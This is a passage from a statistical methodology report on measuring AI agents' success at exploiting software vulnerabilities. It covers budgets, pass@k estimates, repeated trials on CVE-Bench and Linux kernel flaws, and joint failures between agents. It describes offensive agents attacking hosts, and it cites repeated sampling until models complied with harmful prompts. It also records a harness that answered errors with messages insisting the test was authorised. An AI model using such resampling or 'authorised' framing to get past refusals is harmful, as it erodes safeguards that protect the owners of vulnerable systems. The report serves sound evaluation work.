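If an agent never succeeds, the evaluator has no cost per success to report. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a target that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. It also cautions that cost per success suits attackers who can try many systems and fail without consequences. A state group attacking one well-defended system may get only a few attempts before someone notices, so its chance of success on each attempt matters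 more than the cost.

### Telling "failed" from "cut off"

If the score was still rising with budget when the runs stopped, it is only a lower bound, and some of the failures are probably attempts that ran out of budget. If the score had been flat for some time, more of the same kind of budget is unlikely to help.

McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast a model's score is still rising at the token limit. They subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the limit, then divide by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (about 0.301) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, the gain is about 10 percentage points. They treat a gain below 1 point as a plateau.

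That threshold is very low, since with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes among the 355 attempts are enough for the curve to count as rising. In a small test, though, the absence of late successes proves little, because an agent with one attempt at each of 40 targets might have none between 25 and 50 million tokens by chance.

The rule also needs adapting for a single target, because if every attempt failed, the curve is flat at zero whether the agent had no chance or was a few minutes from success. The evaluator has to look at how each attempt ended and at any partial progress, such as the tiers reached in ExploitBench or the steps completed in The Last Ones.

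| How the attempt ended | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit, while still making progress | Cut off | A larger budget |
| At the limit, after a long period without progress | Stuck | A fresh attempt or another scaffold |
| Before the limit, because the agent gave up | Not the budget | Reading the transcript; a message asking the agent to continue |
| At the limit, with no way to measure progress | Unclear | One or two much longer attempts |

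Why attempts end can differ greatly between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. When models learned whether each submission was correct, about 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the budget ran out, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A larger budget could turn some of those TerminalBench failures into successes but would do little for SWE-Bench Pro.

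Short runs can still be useful for comparing models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, although the full evaluation allowed 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs may not show whether a model could exploit a particular target.

### Where a larger budget does not help

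Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, the scores of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from about 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit.

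In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that agents got better at capture-the-flag challenges with more compute, but that their success at investigating attacks as defenders depended more on disciplined tool use.

More tokens may also fail to give the agent an idea it lacks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve another model through further training. With about 14 million additional tokens, the score on the hardest benchmark rose by one problem, which could have been chance. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one. If agents attacking a known vulnerability behave the same way, a larger budget won't help them find an approach they all miss.

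Studies also differ on how long the gains continue. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period, though the largest useful budget grows over time. This is compatible with AISI's results if AISI's limits were below the point where the newest models level off. Fifty million tokens may already be too few for long attacks, since Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the hardened Zero Energy network used 73.1 million.

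Most of this evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks rather than collections of real CVEs. An agent attacking a known vulnerability can usually test its exploit, so there is good reason to expect similar gains from a larger budget, but the right budget may be quite different. Before concluding that targets are beyond an agent's ability because it failed every attempt, an evaluator should rerun at least a few of them with several times the original budget.

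## Repeating the trial on one target

Even with a large budget, an agent can fail on a target in one trial and succeed in the next. Language models generate text partly at random, so two trials under identical conditions soon diverge. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many times to repeat each trial, and what to conclude if the agent fails every time.

### The chance of at least one success

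The per-target success rate, p, is the probability that a given agent succeeds on a given target in one trial. Each trial fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 20% chance of success per trial has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials and an 89% chance in ten. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k trials, averaged over all targets.

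Nobody knows p, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from recorded trials. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula. For a target with two successes in ten trials, that gives 67% for five trials. But this method gives answers that are too low on average. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the standard correction comes from the paper that introduced Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. After n trials with c successes, the estimate for one target is

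1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded trials that contain no success. With two successes in ten trials, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain none, so the estimate is 78%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all targets. The result is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times.

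The formula needs at least k trials per target. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer, because the expected value of any estimate from n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. With exactly k trials, the formula gives 1 for a target the agent solved at least once and 0 for any other. A pass@5 from five trials per target is therefore the share of targets the agent solved at least once.

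All of this assumes that the trials are independent. They are not if an agent can find files left over from an earlier trial, as happened in AISI's tests, or if a fault affects several trials in a row.

### What a run of failures rules out

If an agent fails every trial, its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which concerns small medical trials, derives the upper limit for an event that never occurred. The limit is the value of p at which k straight failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives

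upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Beyond about 30 trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. An evaluator needs 29 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 10% or more, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more.

Five trials per target is a common choice in this field, but an agent that succeeds almost half of the time could still fail all five. Such an agent would be a serious threat to anyone running the vulnerable program, because an attacker could try again.

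The limit also applies to each target individually. If an agent had a 45% chance of succeeding in each trial on each of 40 targets, it would fail all five trials on about two of them. An evaluator who later selects the targets the agent always failed will therefore include some on which it was just unlucky.

### Why an average hides the structure

An agent that succeeds in 40% of its trials may have a moderate chance on every target, or it may always succeed on some and never on others. The table compares three invented sets of targets, each with an average success rate of 40%. In the spread set, the rates follow a Beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), with many targets near 0%, many near 100% and some in between.

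| Target set | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | All of five trials succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: p = 0.4 on every target | 40% | 92% | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Spread: p varies widely | 40% | 66% | 74% | 89% | 17% |
| Split: p = 1 on two targets in five, 0 on the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The agent's failures on the uniform set are due to chance, and a few more trials remove nearly all of them, but repeating the trials on the split set changes nothing. An evaluator who ran the agent once on each target would get about the same score for all three sets.

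These examples span the possible range. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when every target has the same p and lowest when every p is 0 or 1. The lower limit is the average itself, and the upper limit is the value the formula gives when that average is used as p for every target. The closer a result is to the lower limit, the more the targets differ in p.

The last column reports pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) defines it as the average of p^k over all tasks, where p is the probability of success in a single trial of a task. Variation in p between tasks moves pass^k and pass@k in opposite directions, so reporting both makes that variation easy to see. If the two are close, another trial rarely changes the outcome.

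### PenForge and its baselines

CVE-Bench results are a good test of repeated trials because several teams have run five trials on each of its 40 targets and reported both pass@1 and pass@5. *PenForge* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was not given the description of the flaw. A planner surveys the website, ranks the likely types of attack and builds a specialised agent for the most promising one. If that agent fails, the planner builds another for the next type.

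PenForge succeeded in 20.5% of its trials. If all targets were alike, it would have solved about 68% of them at least once in five trials, or 27 of the 40. It solved 12, or 30%. The same calculation for the three older agents with which Huang and colleagues compare it also gives a shortfall each time:

| Agent | Success per trial | Expected over five trials if all targets were alike | Actual result over five trials | Successes on the targets it solved at all |
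|---|---|---|---|---|
| PenForge | 20.5% | 68% | 30% (12 targets) | 41 of 60 trials |
| T-Agent | 8% | 34% | 10% (4 targets) | 16 of 20 trials |
| AutoGPT | 3% | 14% | 10% (4 targets) | 6 of 20 trials |
| Cy-Agent | 1% | 5% | 2.5% (1 target) | 2 of 5 trials |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. PenForge's 20.5% is 41 successes in 200 trials. All 41 came from 12 targets, on which it succeeded about two-thirds of the time. That rate is somewhat too high, because it excludes any target on which the agent had a fair chance but failed all five trials. Even so, PenForge's results resemble the split set much more than the uniform one. If its targets had been equally difficult, it would have failed every trial on about 13 of them, but it failed every trial on 28.

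The pattern is probably real for AutoGPT and Cy-Agent too, although they had so few successes that the gaps look small. If all targets were equally hard, AutoGPT's six successes would fall on four or fewer targets only about 2% of the time, and Cy-Agent's two would fall on the same target about as often.

The totals also allow a rough estimate of how many new targets a sixth trial on every target would have solved. The estimate is the number of targets solved exactly once, divided by the five trials already run on each target. PenForge can have solved at most four targets exactly once, because with five or more the total could not have reached 41. The 40 extra trials would therefore have added an estimated 0.8 targets at most.

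PenForge's design may be part of the reason. One PenForge trial already includes several attempts with different types of attack, so a new trial may mostly repeat what the planner has tried. The main problem Huang and colleagues found in the failures was misuse of tools, where an agent chose the wrong program or gave the right one unsuitable settings. A model that doesn't know how to use a tool will probably make similar mistakes in the next trial.

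The table is less useful for comparing the four agents with one another. The three older ones ran on GPT-4o, so PenForge's higher score may come as much from its newer model as from its planner.

### Known flaws in the Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that retested failures in several more trials. It used 100 known flaws in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, all from a Google programme that pays people for working exploits. An agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max received the patch for each flaw and had to write a program that triggered the flaw, which is only part of what a full exploit requires.

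The agent triggered 56 of the flaws in one run through the set and 52 in another. It triggered 45 in both runs and 18 in only one, so it triggered 63 at least once. Pu and colleagues then reran only the 37 that the agent had failed to trigger in either run. It triggered one of these in the third run and no more in further runs.

If all 100 flaws had been equally hard, two runs that each triggered 54% of them would have triggered about 79 at least once and 29 both times. The results fit far better with a model in which the agent had an 84% chance of triggering each of 64 flaws and no chance of triggering the other 36. Under that model, the agent would trigger about 46 flaws twice and 17 once, and a third run would add one or two new ones. In practice, it triggered 45 twice and 18 once, and the third run added one.

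In this model, a failure is more informative than the general upper limit suggests. Based on two straight failures alone, the upper limit on p is 78%. But the other 99 results suggest that moderate success rates are rare, so a flaw the agent has failed to exploit twice has about a 96% chance of being in the hopeless group. An evaluator can use this reasoning only after running enough targets to see that pattern, and it could be wrong for a target unlike the others.

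The data cannot show that p is exactly zero for the remaining 36 flaws, but a single further run through them without a success implies that their average success rate is below about 8%. The evaluator fixed this group before that run, so the calculation is not biased by selecting unlucky targets afterwards.

Newer models show a similar pattern in a related task. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on finding flaws in Android apps, and some of the agents used models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The study ran each of 250 combinations of agent, app and conditions twice, and 124 of the 500 runs succeeded. The published rates imply that 47 combinations succeeded twice and 30 succeeded once. If every combination had been equally likely to succeed, about 109 would have succeeded at least once, but only 77 did. Still, a single run of each would have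 missed about 15 of those 77, so the second run was well worth doing.

### How pass@k grows when p varies

Repeating the trial on a single target quickly raises the chance of solving it at least once. If each trial has a 40% chance of success, each further trial cuts the remaining chance of failure by 40%. Across a whole set of targets, the gains usually slow down because the easy targets are soon solved and only the hard ones are left.

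Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how quickly the gains from repeated attempts slow. Earlier studies had found that when models make many attempts at a set of problems, the gap between the average success rate and 100% shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. This was puzzling because the gap for each individual problem should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. The team checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts that models were supposed to refuse, and found that the gap did shrink exponentially for each one.

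This happens because a small share of problems have extremely low success rates and make up nearly all of the remaining failures after thousands of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the gap after k attempts shrinks like k^(−b), for some b > 0, if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b − 1) near p = 0. The converse also holds under mild further assumptions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law directly for 1 − pass@k.

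The spread set in the table above has b = 0.4, so each time the number of trials doubles, the share of unsolved targets falls by only about a quarter. It is 26% after ten trials and 11% after a hundred. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which also uses a Beta distribution, finds that the long-run rate of improvement depends mainly on the parameter that governs how common hard problems are. An agent can therefore get much better at easy targets without extra trials becoming any more productive.

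One model in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. It complied with every harmful prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no very hard prompts to slow the rise in its average success rate.

Sets of software vulnerabilities may depart from the law in the opposite direction. If a target is broken or the agent lacks a necessary tool, p is exactly zero for that target, and pass@k for the set levels off below 100% however many trials the evaluator runs. This is hard to tell apart from a power law, because after 100 failures a target with a success rate of one in 10,000 looks the same as an impossible one.

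Evaluators can also estimate pass@k for more trials than they can run. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of Beta distributions to the number of successes on each task, then calculate pass@k for any k. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, with 80 trials per question. When they used five of those trials to predict results over 60, the average error was about 5 to 7 percentage points on the two mathematics sets, compared with 13 to 15 for predictions from the observed rates. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the method's error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for observed rates.

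The uncertainty is much larger for a set the size of CVE-Bench. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. That study did not test agents on vulnerabilities, and the method depends on independent trials. Tironi and colleagues recommend the ordinary unbiased formula when an evaluator already has at least k trials per target.

### Four hundred runs against one host

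CVE-Bench studies use many targets and few trials. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026), an independent researcher, instead ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable host, using the same prompt and scaffold throughout. Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model one to ten times.

The host ran three services: a web application with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anyone. These are textbook weaknesses rather than CVEs. The models were small or fairly old. The agent had 25 turns per run, and complete success meant exploiting all three.

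| Model | All three services (95% interval) | Two | One | None | Why runs fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 (77–91) | 7 | 0 | 8 | Gave up early (8), reached the turn limit (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 (51–70) | 2 | 6 | 31 | Provider errors (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 (46–65) | 38 | 6 | 0 | Reached the turn limit (23), declared the job finished too soon (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 (17–34) | 36 | 18 | 21 | Declared the job finished too soon (52), gave up early (20), reached the turn limit (3) |

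A single run of any of these models would have been a poor guide to its success rate. GPT-4o-mini completed the attack in 56 runs and failed in 44. A hundred runs also show how each model tends to fail, which suggests what to change. GPT-4o-mini might do better with more turns, since 23 of its failed runs ended while it was still working. More turns would do little for Qwen, which usually stopped by itself after exploiting one or two services. Gemini exited early eight times, each time because a scan reported that the host seemed to be down and the model treated that result as correct.

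GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences across its 100 runs. Its 56 complete successes all followed different sequences, so an evaluator who reads a few transcripts and sees a different sequence in each cannot conclude from this that the agent's result is unstable.

### When outages look like refusals

A later check of the complete logs found no refusals by Claude, although Erdem's earlier draft had reported that it refused the task in 42% of its runs. Anthropic's servers had been overloaded and had returned an error message for 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests. The harness recorded every such error as a refusal. It then sent the model a message stressing that the test was authorised if the error came early in the run, or ended the run if it came later.

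The evidence for the correction is strong. All 91 entries contain the same error text and arrived after about half a second, while Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had already worked through four turns of the attack under the same prompt when the error appeared. Other customers reported the same fault at the time.

Errors affected 42 of the 100 runs, and Claude completed the attack in three of those anyway. It had 61 complete successes in total, so it must have succeeded in all 58 runs without an error. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, 58 straight successes put its success rate in error-free runs at 95% or higher. Claude was probably more reliable than Gemini when Claude's provider was working, although Gemini's 85% is the highest success rate in the table.

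Erdem still treats the 61% as comparable with the other models' results because the errors had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. That seems wrong, since counting the interrupted runs as failures lowered the model's score. An evaluator should rerun such trials or leave them out, and report how many there were.

The outage also shows the danger of assuming that trials are independent. After one error, the next request in the same run failed 88% of the time, and errors became more common through the night. Claude exploited the web application in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. An evaluator who ran only ten trials at the worst time might have seen ten failures. The formula would then have given an upper limit of 26% for an agent whose real success rate was above 95%.

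The study has other flaws that affect the comparison between models. The scaffold set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.3 for three of the models but left Claude at its default of 1.0. Qwen also received the whole history of each run, while the other three received only the opening messages and roughly the last five exchanges. Qwen tried a password found on one service on another in 57% of runs. Claude and Gemini never did, but the password may no longer have been in the history they received.

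The scaffold also told a model to move on after three turns in the same stage of the attack, so some of the consistency between runs may come from the scaffold. A database-testing program kept results from earlier runs, so 398 of the 400 runs did not start completely fresh. Erdem estimates that this shortened a run by 5 to 30 seconds.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval around a 50% success rate extends about 18 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect large differences between models but not moderate ones. This is sensible for a study of one target, but a 40-target benchmark would require 1,200 trials per agent, many of them on targets where the outcome is already clear.

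### What another trial can change

Repeating a trial shows whether a failure came from bad luck or a lasting obstacle, and it can also expose intermittent faults. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) ran their agent ten times on each of seven vulnerable services. It succeeded in 59 of the 70 trials, and at least seven times on every service. On one service it failed twice, both times because the scaffold could not connect to a session that the agent had already opened on the target. At these success rates, two or three trials per service would nearly always have produced at least one success.

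PentestGPT had very different results on the same test. It is an older system and not fully an agent, because a person has to pass its commands to the target. It succeeded in 13 of 70 trials, but never on three of the services. Li and colleagues' own agent exploited each of those three at least seven times, so those services were exploitable. Finding out what PentestGPT was doing wrong would probably have been more useful than running ten more trials.

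Repeating a trial under the same conditions doesn't help if the target is broken, a tool is missing or the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Pu and colleagues examined 13 kernel flaws that their agent didn't trigger in any version of the experiment. In three cases the test environment was at fault, for example because the kernel's settings differed from those the flaw required. In eight, the agent had misunderstood the flaw. Plain repetition looks promising only for the other two, where the agent had to hit a very brief moment in the program's operation.

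Changing the conditions of a trial may help when repeating it does not. The agent failed on one kernel flaw in every version of the experiment except one with a simpler prompt. In that run, it read a part of the source code that it had otherwise skipped and found a condition it needed to trigger the flaw. This single success may have been luck, but the transcript shows that reading that code made the difference.

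A practical plan is to run every target three to five times, replace any trials spoiled by provider or harness errors, and then repeat only the targets where every trial failed. If ten trials on a target all fail, it is usually better to read the transcripts and change the budget, tools or scaffold than to run another ten. The extra trials should not go into the average success rate, because they all come from hard targets and would pull it down.

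Publishing the number of successes and trials for each target would let readers do all these calculations themselves. The counts would not show how a different agent would do, because p describes one agent, with one set of tools and one budget, on one target.

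## Measuring whether agents fail together

Two agents that each fail on 40% of the targets may fail on the same ones or on different ones. If they fail on the same ones, an attacker gains little from having both, and the models may share a weakness. To measure the overlap, an evaluator runs both agents on the same targets and counts how many targets both failed on, only one failed on, and neither failed on.

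### Four measures of joint failure

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides a large example, though it used general tasks rather than exploitation. Two agents, both running the model Mistral Small, attempted 6,000 "missions", such as working out an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. A program scored each agent's work.

| | Second agent failed | Second agent succeeded | Total |
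|---|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 2,177 | 189 | 2,366 (39.4%) |
| First agent succeeded | 52 | 3,582 | 3,634 |
| Total | 2,229 (37.2%) | 3,771 | 6,000 |

The simplest measure divides the joint failure rate by the product of the two agents' separate failure rates, which is the joint rate that independence predicts. Here the product is 14.6%, but both agents failed on 36.3% of the missions, so the ratio is about 2.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar ratio for checking whether an AI reviewer misses the same flaws that an AI programmer introduces. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the two fail together less often than chance would predict. The ratio is nearly useless when failures are common. If two agents each fail on 90% of the targets, independence predicts 81% joint failure, so the ratio can't exceed 1.11 even if they fail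 on exactly the same targets.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. On the missions where the first agent failed, the odds that the second also failed were 2,177 to 189, or about 11.5 to 1. Where the first agent succeeded, they were about 1 to 69. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 790. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 784 because they add a half to each count so that the calculation still works when a count is zero. An odds ratio of 1 means the agents fail independently. The agents' separate failure rates don't limit the odds ratio, so it is a good way to compare pairs of agents with different abilities. It is unstable in small tests, and with 40 targets a different result on one of them can halve it.

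Cohen's kappa measures how often the agents had the same result, corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The two agents had the same result on 96.0% of the missions, compared with the 52.7% expected if their results were independent. This gives a kappa of 0.92, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two pass/fail records, is also 0.92. Neither measure can reach 1 if one agent fails more often than the other.

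The most practical measure is how many more targets are solved when another agent is added. The second agent succeeded on 189 (8%) of the 2,366 missions the first had failed. If their failures had been independent, it would have succeeded on about 63%. As with a second scaffold, the evaluator should compare the gain with what another trial of the first agent would add.

In this experiment, the second agent received the first one's work, so it could have repeated the first one's mistakes. That does not explain the whole result, because Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested pairs that worked separately, as agents in a vulnerability test would. When both agents in a separate pair ran Mistral Small, they both failed 83–85% of the missions that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% when the second agent received the first one's work.

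### Why independent agents still fail together

If some targets are harder than others, agents with nothing in common will still fail together at a rate above the product of their individual failure rates. An excess over that product therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents share a weakness.

Suppose half the targets are easy and half are hard. Agents A and B each fail on an easy target 10% of the time and on a hard one 90% of the time, and their trials don't affect each other. Each agent fails half of its trials overall, so the product of their failure rates is 25%. But both fail on 1% of the easy targets and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. If A has failed, the target is probably hard, so B will probably fail too.

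Let q be an agent's failure rate on a given target, which is 1 − p. If the two agents' trials on each target are independent, then over the whole set

P(both fail) = mean(q_A) × mean(q_B) + Cov(q_A, q_B).

Calculating the covariance means subtracting each agent's average failure rate from its failure rate on each target, multiplying the two agents' differences, and averaging the products over all targets. In the example, both agents' failure rates are 40 percentage points above their averages on hard targets and 40 below on easy ones, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding this to 0.25 gives 0.41.

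The covariance depends on whether the same targets are hard for both agents. In the table, agent A stays the same and agent B varies, but B's average failure rate is always 50%.

| B's failure rate on targets easy for A | B's failure rate on targets hard for A | Covariance | Both fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.16 | 41% | 21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.16 | 9% | 0.05 |

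An evaluator who runs every trial separately on a fresh copy of the target can normally assume that the trials are independent, so the covariance accounts for the entire excess. A provider outage that hits both agents at once is an exception.

The formula also applies to two trials of a single agent, in which case the covariance is the variance of q across targets. This variance makes repeated trials less productive than they would be if all targets were equally hard. If A and B fail together about as often as two trials of A do, and about as often as two trials of B do, then the same targets are hard for both agents.

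### The origin in multi-version software

The formula comes from research on reliable software. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately, so that a computer could run all the versions and accept the output that most of them produce. This is much safer than running a single program if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together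 in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments gave similar results. It also notes that using several versions still helped, since in the 1986 data, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

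Joint failures are an imperfect guide to shared weakness, as the faults in these programs show. Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but two or more of them failed together because of it on only eight tests. Another mistake, a missing case in a geometry check, made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. How often a shared mistake causes joint failures therefore depends on the rest of each program.

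Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separately written versions of a program could fail together. They treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write, and defined the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that fail on it. They proved that versions fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. For two versions, the probability that both fail exceeds the product of their separate failure probabilities by the variance of the difficulty.

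The effect can be very large when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs, most of them very rare, whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 0.7. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

In this model, the same inputs are hard for every team. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows teams to use different methods, so an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so versions built with deliberately different methods could fail together less often than if they failed independently. This seems hard to achieve in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive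 correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one only in an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

A weaker result holds without negative covariance. The joint failure rate of agents A and B is never higher than the average of the joint failure rates for two trials of A and two trials of B, because the average of (q_A − q_B)² can't be negative. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as two trials of either agent when those two rates are equal, but two trials of the better agent may beat the mixed pair when they differ.

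Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. That is almost four times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults they had examined came from ambiguity. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

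In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. These studies measure how agent-written programs fail on test inputs, not how agents fail at tasks, but the same formula applies to both.

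### When the second agent runs a different model

Bhardwaj and colleagues also replaced the model behind the second agent, first with a smaller one from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) and then with one from another vendor (Google's Gemma 3 12B). The last column shows how many of the first agent's failed missions the second agent completed.

| Second agent's model | Its failure rate | Both predicted to fail | Both failed | Odds ratio | Phi | Missions gained |
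|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 784 | 0.92 | 189 (8.0%) |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 131 | 0.75 | 66 (2.8%) |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 107 | 0.82 | 289 (12.7%) |

Using a different model clearly weakened the association, both here and when the agents worked separately. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. Phi is lower for the two models from the same vendor than for the two from different vendors, mostly because Ministral 8B fails much more often than Mistral Small. The odds ratio, which accounts for this gap in failure rates, does not differ significantly between the two pairings.

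Ministral 8B also added the fewest missions, fewer than a second copy of Mistral Small. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where adding a different but less reliable method can work less well than using the original method twice. An evaluator who wants to solve more targets should therefore choose a second agent that is both different and good.

Even with Gemma, joint failure exceeded the prediction by 19 percentage points, nearly 90% of the excess for two copies of Mistral Small. The models may share a weakness, but differences in task difficulty could explain most of the excess. The missions came from six generators, each producing its own type of task. Suppose the six types were equally common, and two agents always failed on two of them but each failed independently on 9% of the missions in the other four. Each agent would fail on 39% of all missions and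 both would fail on 34%, close to the result with Gemma.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The best-known evidence that language models make similar mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

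Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing two strong models from competing companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as a joint failure rate. Two models could fail on almost entirely different questions and still give the same wrong answer every time on the few they both missed. Two agents could also fail on exactly the same targets for unrelated reasons. In a vulnerability test, the closest equivalent to agreeing on a wrong answer would be two agents trying the same wrong approach, and an evaluator would have to read the transcripts to identify it.

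Two models choosing the same wrong answer is in one respect stronger evidence of a common cause than both merely missing the question. Difficulty explains why both miss it, but not why they choose the same one of nine wrong answers. The common cause may still be in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in a comparison had answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and for six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer.

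Faulty questions may also partly explain why accurate models agree more. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their "errors". On those questions, good models will agree on the correct answer.

### How many targets and trials it takes

One trial per agent on each target is enough to show that two agents' failures are associated, if there are enough targets. When both agents fail about half of the time, an evaluator needs about 85 targets for an 80% chance of detecting a phi of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 29 for a phi of 0.5. A 40-target benchmark can reliably detect a phi of about 0.43 or more. Comparing two pairs of agents takes far more targets, roughly 300 to distinguish a phi of 0.6 from one of 0.4, or somewhat fewer if both pairs are tested on the same ones.

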